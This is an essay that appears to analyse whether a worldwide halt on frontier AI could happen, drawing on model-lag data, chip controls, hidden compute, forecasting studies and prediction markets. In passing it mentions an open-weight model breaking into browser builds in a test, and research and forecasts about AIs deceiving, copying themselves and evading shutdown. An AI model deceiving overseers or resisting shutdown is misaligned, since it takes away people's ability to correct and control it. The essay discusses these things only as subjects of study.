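Diffusion, the spread of methods, models and skills from the leading developers to others, has been fast. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

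Other measures put the followers further back:

| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best model in December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

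Developers can prepare their models for tests whose questions are public, so the private tests are probably a better guide to general ability. Raschka also notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. So the American lead over China is probably longer than three months, and Amodei's range of 6–12 months is plausible.

A model that is months behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. It did so by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

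### Learning from a rival's answers

Followers stay close partly through distillation, in which a developer sends a more capable model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This spares the developer much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress among followers is therefore copying.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to prevent distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because the companies' safeguards were becoming more effective. One person familiar with the matter said the new American rule on rented chips could push the launch into 2027.

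Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. If each release still brought the same improvement, the company would progress at half its former speed. After a year, a three-month lag behind a developer that did not slow down would grow to nine months.

This is some of the best evidence that compute still constrains Chinese developers. If better algorithms could easily replace chips, losing the chips would not delay Moonshot so much. But the sources are anonymous, and the forecast describes a complete loss of access, which has not happened.

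Z.ai has also responded to the shortage by improving its methods. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times larger. This is the company's own claim, and a model with fewer parameters does not always need less training. Still, a shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to look for ways to use fewer of them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes how the chip rule and the American companies' crackdown are squeezing Chinese developers at the same time.

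A halt would limit what distillation could achieve. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models, so a secret project could still learn from them. This might bring the project close to the frozen frontier with fairly little compute, but distillation would help it much less in going further, because nobody would have a better model to learn from.

### What each side concludes

Someone who thinks nobody can stop the race might take China's short lag as proof that chips matter little. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With a seventh of the American compute and methods improving threefold a year, China should take about 22 months to catch up even if the leader stopped improving. Its best models appear to be less than half that far behind, though the leader is still improving.

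A supporter of a halt can reply that China's compute has been growing too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If a follower's compute grows that fast while its methods improve threefold a year, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and it makes the same gain in about nine months. A halt would stop the growth in compute and leave only the better methods. On this view, a follower that lags only briefly during a race could still take much longer to catch up during a halt.

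The reply is persuasive about a halt that binds everyone, but it doesn't support the case for an American pause that China ignores. Both sides should expect Chinese companies to catch up three to twelve months into such a pause, or later if Kokotajlo is right that they depend on American progress.

How long a worldwide halt could last depends on hidden chips as well as on algorithms. Suppose that, with today's methods, a dangerous model would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed a tenth of that. Suppose also that a secret project is willing to train for a year, at the speeds in MIRI's figures. Methods would be good enough for it to begin after:

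| Hidden H100s | h = 2 months | h = 8 months | h = 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 months | 7 years | 13 years |
| 500 | 1 year | 4 years | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 3 months | 13 months | 2 years |

If a dangerous model would take ten times as much compute, every figure in the h = 8 column rises by 27 months.

A pessimist who expects automated research and a large hidden data centre is in the bottom left corner. Even then, the year of training would bring the total to about 15 months, long enough for a short pause to write safety rules but not for a treaty like MIRI's. This roughly fits Amodei's position that governments cannot stop AI but should slow it and keep restricting China's chips. Limits on compute can be worth having for a few years even if they eventually fail, as Carlsmith argues of temporary restraint in general.

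The top row applies to an optimist who trusts inspectors to find every cluster of more than 16 chips. In that row, a halt could outlast the ten years of Plan A if h were at least 11 months. MIRI's treaty might have to last for decades, so it would need the ban on research to slow progress much further. In the faster version of the research model, with research effort at a tenth of its old level, a project with 500 hidden chips would have to wait about 40 years, but one with 10,000 only four or five. Under those assumptions, a ban on research could make MIRI's treaty last for decades, but only if inspectors found every large hidden cluster.

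## Which of these disagreements evidence could settle

A lasting worldwide halt would need Washington to restrain its companies, Beijing to accept equal limits, inspectors to catch cheats, and limits on chips to hold out against better algorithms. If all of these are necessary, the chance of a halt is roughly:

P(Washington acts) × P(Beijing agrees) × P(checks work) × P(limits last)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The second, for example, is the chance that Beijing would agree if Washington were already willing, which may be much higher than the chance that it would agree today. Suppose two observers fill in the chain with these numbers, which are only illustrative:

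| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Washington acts | 50% | 10% |
| Beijing agrees | 50% | 10% |
| Checks work | 70% | 30% |
| Limits last | 70% | 30% |
| Chance of a halt | 12% | 0.09% |

The optimist and the pessimist both think a halt probably won't happen, but the optimist considers it 136 times as likely as the pessimist does. Their estimates for any single step never differ by more than a factor of five.

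Because the probabilities multiply, it is natural to divide the gap on a logarithmic scale. The two political steps account for 2 × log 5 out of log 136, or about two thirds of the gap. The pessimist's estimate would rise to about 2% if she accepted the optimist's view of Washington and Beijing, but to only 0.5% if she instead accepted his view of inspections and algorithms. Other people would divide the gap differently. Someone who thought checks had a 1% chance of working, because of hidden data centres, would disagree with the optimist mostly about technology.

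### Where the chain misleads

It is easy to fill in the second step as though Beijing would decide without regard to whatever had changed Washington's mind. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that frightens both governments. After it, each has an 80% chance of accepting a halt, and without it only 2%. Each government then has about a 10% chance of accepting, which is the pessimist's figure. If the two decisions were unrelated, the chance that both accepted would be 1%. But the same event would influence both, so the chance is more than six times as high:

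0.1 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 0.9 × 0.02<sup>2</sup> ≈ 6.4%

Frightened governments would probably also pay for more inspectors and close more laboratories, which would improve the last two steps. But if Washington became willing to stop because American developers had fallen behind, Beijing might become less willing.

Multiplying the chances of each step in a chain can also make almost any outcome look unlikely if the chain is long enough. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of about 11%. A supporter of a halt could use the same method to argue that the race is unlikely to continue, because it will continue only if investors keep funding it, Taiwan keeps making chips, no disaster frightens voters and no major government changes its mind.

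Frontier work might also stop without a treaty. The leading American companies could stop on their own, leaving Chinese developers with no better models to learn from, or countries could sabotage one another's training runs. If the pessimist gave such routes a combined chance of 2%, they would make up more than nine tenths of her total estimate that frontier work will stop, and arguing with her about treaties would hardly change that estimate.

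The odds also depend on the kind of pause. A pause in the United States alone needs only the first step, so these two observers would put its probability at 50% and 10%. A short worldwide pause needs all four steps, but the last is much easier because algorithms have less time to improve.

### What people could measure, and what they would have to try

Researchers could test some of these beliefs now. Others would remain uncertain until a government tried to intervene, and a few depend mostly on a person's prior, or what they expect before looking at evidence specific to the case.

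| Belief | How to learn more | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Repeat METR's assessment at other companies | Measurable now |
| How fast methods improve without more chips | Give research teams a fixed supply of chips and track their progress | Measurable now, in part |
| How well inspectors find hidden chips | Have one team hide chips and another look for them | Measurable now, in part |
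| Whether Beijing would accept equal limits | Make a detailed offer | Only by trying |
| Whether China would slow down if America did | Pause American development | Only by trying |
| Whether a ban on research would hold | Pass one and enforce it | Only by trying |
| Whether governments would change course after a disaster | Compare past disasters | Mostly prior |
| Whether a halt could last for decades | Compare past treaties | Mostly prior |

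The danger of superintelligence is hard to place in this table. Researchers can test today's models for deception or a tendency to resist shutdown, but observers disagree on how much those tests reveal about a far more capable system, and the only direct test would be to build one.

Some tests would put much more of the American lead at risk than others. The United States could offer China a trial inspection of one data centre in each country without giving up any of its lead. An American pause of a few weeks would reveal little about whether Chinese developers depend on American progress, because Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months. A pause long enough to show this could use up most of the lead.

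Evidence also has to address the belief behind a person's conclusion. Mowshowitz lists three basic objections to a pause: that countries and companies cannot coordinate one, that AI's potential is too great to give up, and that AI will not become powerful enough to make one necessary. A successful trial inspection would answer only the first objection, and a frightening new model would answer only the third. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, similarly sorts the arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. No measurement will settle what the word "stop" should mean, or how many years of medical progress people should give up to reduce a risk to their grandchildren.

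### Which history to compare it with

Most people's expectations about a halt depend on which past events they think it would resemble. Someone who has ordinary treaty-making in mind might think of the law of the sea. Countries began negotiating the present convention in 1973 and finished it in 1982, but it didn't take effect until 1994. The United States objected to its rules on seabed mining and has never ratified it. If a treaty to halt AI followed the same course, it would take effect long after superintelligence arrived, and the United States might not join.

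Chernobyl is one example of politics after a shock. The reactor exploded in April 1986. That September, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that obliges governments to warn one another of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and it took effect a month later. Diplomats can evidently work fast when frightened. But the convention is much more like the channel for AI incidents than a halt. The Soviet Union did not close the rest of the power station, whose last reactor ran until 2000.

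The same person can accept both comparisons. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey, carried out in spring 2026, of 362 people with knowledge of foreign policy or AI. More than 80% expected the world's rules for AI to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. Yet more than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make the rules more coherent, and only 9% thought it would have little effect. Most were therefore pessimistic about ordinary politics but more hopeful about politics after a disaster. Their answers don't show how much more coherent the rules would become, and common rules need not include a halt. The sample was also 84% North American, so it is a poor guide to what people in Beijing expect.

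Carlsmith points out that many people judge AI regulation by their opinion of regulation in general. He accepts that general views can matter, but thinks the possibility of human extinction makes AI unusual enough that people should consider it on its own terms. A sceptic could reply that campaigners nearly always think their own cause is exceptional. The better test is whether AI differs from earlier cases in a way that would change what governments do. The risk of extinction would change it if leaders believed in that risk, because they could not expect to survive themselves. But a leader who doubts the danger will treat AI like any other valuable technology, so the regulation of earlier technologies is the right comparison for that leader.

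Evidence can eventually overcome a prior, though at first it may seem to push people apart. Suppose the optimist and the pessimist see a series of independent events, each three times as likely if Washington is willing to restrain its companies as if it is not:

| Events seen | Optimist's estimate | Pessimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| One | 75% | 25% |
| Three | 96% | 75% |
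| Five | 99.6% | 96% |

The first event widens the gap from 40 to 50 percentage points, even though both people respond to it correctly. After five events, they almost agree. In practice, they may also disagree about what an event means. The optimist may see the incident channel as the first stage of a treaty. If the pessimist thinks the two governments would have announced it whatever they intended, she should not change her estimate.

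### Two studies of what would change people's minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and eleven were specialists worried about AI, many of them from the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks they read, argued online and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

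Their task was to find questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Neither group moved far towards the other's view during the project:

| Median estimate of the risk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

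Even this movement was partly due to events outside the project. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Rosenberg and colleagues paired sceptics with worried participants and calculated how far the answers to different questions would bring each pair together. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to reduce the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

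One of their examples helps explain why the effect is so small. A sceptic who starts at 1% finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". A "yes" would raise her estimate to 3.4%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.4%. By the study's standards, this is an informative question. But even a "yes" would leave her far below 20%, and four times out of five the answer would be "no", which would move her slightly further away.

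The groups disagreed less about whether AI would eventually do great harm than about when. The median sceptic put the chance of an outcome such as extinction or a large fall in population or well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the median worried participant put it at 40%. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the observation that less intelligent species have often been wiped out when a more intelligent one arrived. The worried participants also put more trust in long theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous.

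In the institute's other study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of extinction, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates of the risk. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites.

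Most of the questions were still not very informative. On a scale where 100% means as useful as knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction, the best question scored 6.3%. It asked about AI causing deaths on a large scale and the world failing to respond well. A question about restrictions on compute scored 0.13%. That score could mean either that the forecasters thought restrictions were unlikely or that they thought restrictions would make little difference to the risk.

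The specialists' answers also show how uncertain the effect of a shock is. Those who considered a major abuse of power by AI systems, such as freezing many people's bank accounts for over a year, thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if one happened than if none did. A commenter objected that such a warning might make people safer by alarming governments. Avital Morris, one of the researchers, replied that only four to six people had answered each question. She added that the worried group in the institute's other study thought a series of disasters that killed many people would reduce the risk of extinction, mostly for the reason the commenter gave. So people who fear AI can disagree about whether governments would learn from a disaster.

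Neither study was about stopping the race, and both had few participants. The institute chose the first group because its members disagreed. Participants predicted how future evidence would change their minds, and those predictions may be wrong. The dispute over a halt should also be easier to settle in one respect, because a treaty or a successful inspection would be direct evidence, whereas events by 2030 can't tell us much about 2100. The July break-in at Hugging Face was closer to the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted than anything they had seen in 2023, though it did not involve an AI copying itself and evading shutdown.

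The first study does suggest that people's views on politics and danger are hard to separate. One of the main differences between the groups was how well they expected society to respond to dangerous AI. Someone may therefore think extinction is unlikely partly because she expects governments to step in. If she then opposes a halt because she thinks extinction is unlikely, she is relying on governments to take action similar to the halt she opposes.

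### When a forecast helps to make itself true

Expectations about a halt can also affect whether it happens. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, a government should go slowly only if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same.

Suppose American officials put that chance at 40% and therefore race. Chinese officials see this and race too, and the Americans conclude that they were right about China. If the Americans had started at 50%, they would have gone slowly, and China might well have done the same. Each forecast comes true, although neither country's goals differ between the two cases.

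Failed talks are hard to interpret. One government may never have been willing to accept a halt, or each may have expected the other to refuse. Only the first case would be evidence that later talks must fail too. Public claims that China will never stop also slightly change what American officials expect, and therefore what they do.

A government that sees no danger will not hold back just because it is confident that its rival will. If American officials wrongly concluded that China would go slowly, they would lose some of their lead. Carlsmith thinks cooperation becomes more likely the more credibly each side signals that it will do its part. Admitting inspectors or delaying a large training run is a more credible signal than a speech, because a government that meant to race would be reluctant to do either.

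Observers also influence one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its members would change their minds over time. The researchers think this is mainly because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new information. But if everyone waits for a colleague to change their mind first, a group may be slow to respond to evidence that all its members have seen.

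### How the predictions of 2026 turned out

Several predictions about politics in 2026 can already be checked, at least in part. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026), written just before Xi arrived in Washington, said that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two leaders might cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was similarly cautious, though its full title adds, "Don't count them out either."

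| Expectation | What happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Amodei, in January: nobody can stop AI or even slow it substantially | The leaders of the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace, but no government imposed one |
| MIRI: a near miss could create political will suddenly | The July break-in led to several bills in Congress but no binding limit on training |
| Campbell: a narrow deal is possible and a sweeping one unlikely | Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents and no limits |
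| Garekar: no major safety law or global cooperation before a major incident | Congress passed none of the main safety bills |

The cautious forecasts did best. People who expect governments to act after a scare have to explain why the first serious one led to so little. They say it did not visibly hurt ordinary people, which is reasonable, but they could easily say the same after the next one. Those who expect nothing to change have to explain why the companies' leaders asked for a slower pace at all. They say that asking commits the leaders to nothing, which is also reasonable but fits OpenAI's pause in training and Anthropic's delay less well.

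Amodei's change of mind about slowing down was the best known. Irving and Mowshowitz also became more worried after the July break-in, and the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward after METR's assessment of Anthropic. All of them were responding to measurable evidence about AI. Their views of what governments would accept changed much less. Amodei still calls a halt infeasible, and the AI Futures Project still wants one as soon as possible. Trump, who could do more than any of them to bring about a halt, dismissed the warnings.

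### Forecasts and dates to watch

Traders on prediction markets have bet on pauses by individual companies, which are much smaller steps than a halt. In June, they gave a 13% chance that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI would pause any training or development for safety reasons before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. The next month, OpenAI paused its training after the break-in, which appears to fit that description. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported that by 10 October, traders on another market gave Anthropic a 40% chance of pausing training before the end of the month. Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November, too late for that bet.

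For governments, the most useful forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert saw these chances that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds:

| By | Chance |
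|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% |
| 2030 | 50% |
| 2034 | 75% |

Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as blocking a release, because Anthropic had already released both models. Blocking one release is far easier than ending frontier development everywhere, so experts who gave a blocked release only an even chance by 2030 presumably thought a worldwide halt by then was much less likely. The AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance, which is higher than many of these experts might accept, but that estimate also covers a deal that slowed AI development without ending it.

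The panel also considered shocks that might change politics. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event happened, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough chance of 16% by 2031. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a disaster of that size would therefore probably come too late to bring about a halt before then. However, the panel answered before the July break-in, and a smaller shock might be enough.

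The next few months should bring evidence on several of the disputed beliefs. *Xi leaves Washington with trade truce extended to January* (Stan, 2026) gives one of the dates when evidence is expected.

| Date | Would support those who think the race can be stopped | Would support those who think it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026, when Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami | They publish rules for the incident channel or open talks on limits | They repeat general statements about safety |
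| January 2027, when Anthropic plans to start its delayed training run | Rivals announce similar delays | Rivals use the weeks to catch up |
| 10 January 2027, when the trade truce expires | The AI talks continue even if the truce does not | A quarrel over tariffs ends the AI talks |
| 17 February 2027, when existing data centres over the limit for Chinese customers need licences | Officials cut off those without one | Officials extend the deadline or grant broad exceptions |
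| During 2027, under the new Congress | A limit on training passes with many Republican votes | Congress deals mainly with electricity bills |
| End of 2027 | AI still needs people to supply the best research ideas, which leaves time to negotiate | AI takes over AI research before governments agree on any limits |
| From January 2029, under a new president | The new administration keeps or tightens existing limits | It repeals them |

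In January, observers can also check a forecast by Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Hammond extended the trend in how often developers release models and found that they would produce a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. He doubted that such a pace would make sense and suspected that developers would keep most models private by then. If releases are still weeks or months apart, the release trend will not have continued, but outsiders will need the evaluators inside the companies to find out whether unreleased models are appearing faster.

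None of these events would settle the matter alone, and some, such as a veto of a training limit that both parties supported, would be ambiguous. To avoid explaining away good news, the pessimist could decide now how much each event would change her estimates. For example, she might think a detailed Chinese proposal for equal limits and foreign inspectors is five times as likely from a government that would accept a halt as from one that would not. Such a proposal should then raise her estimate of the chance that Beijing would accept a halt from 10% to about 36%.

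In 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check most of the questions from its 2023 collaboration. If the AI Futures Project is right about when AI will surpass the best human researchers, that will be about three years too late to help anyone decide whether to stop.
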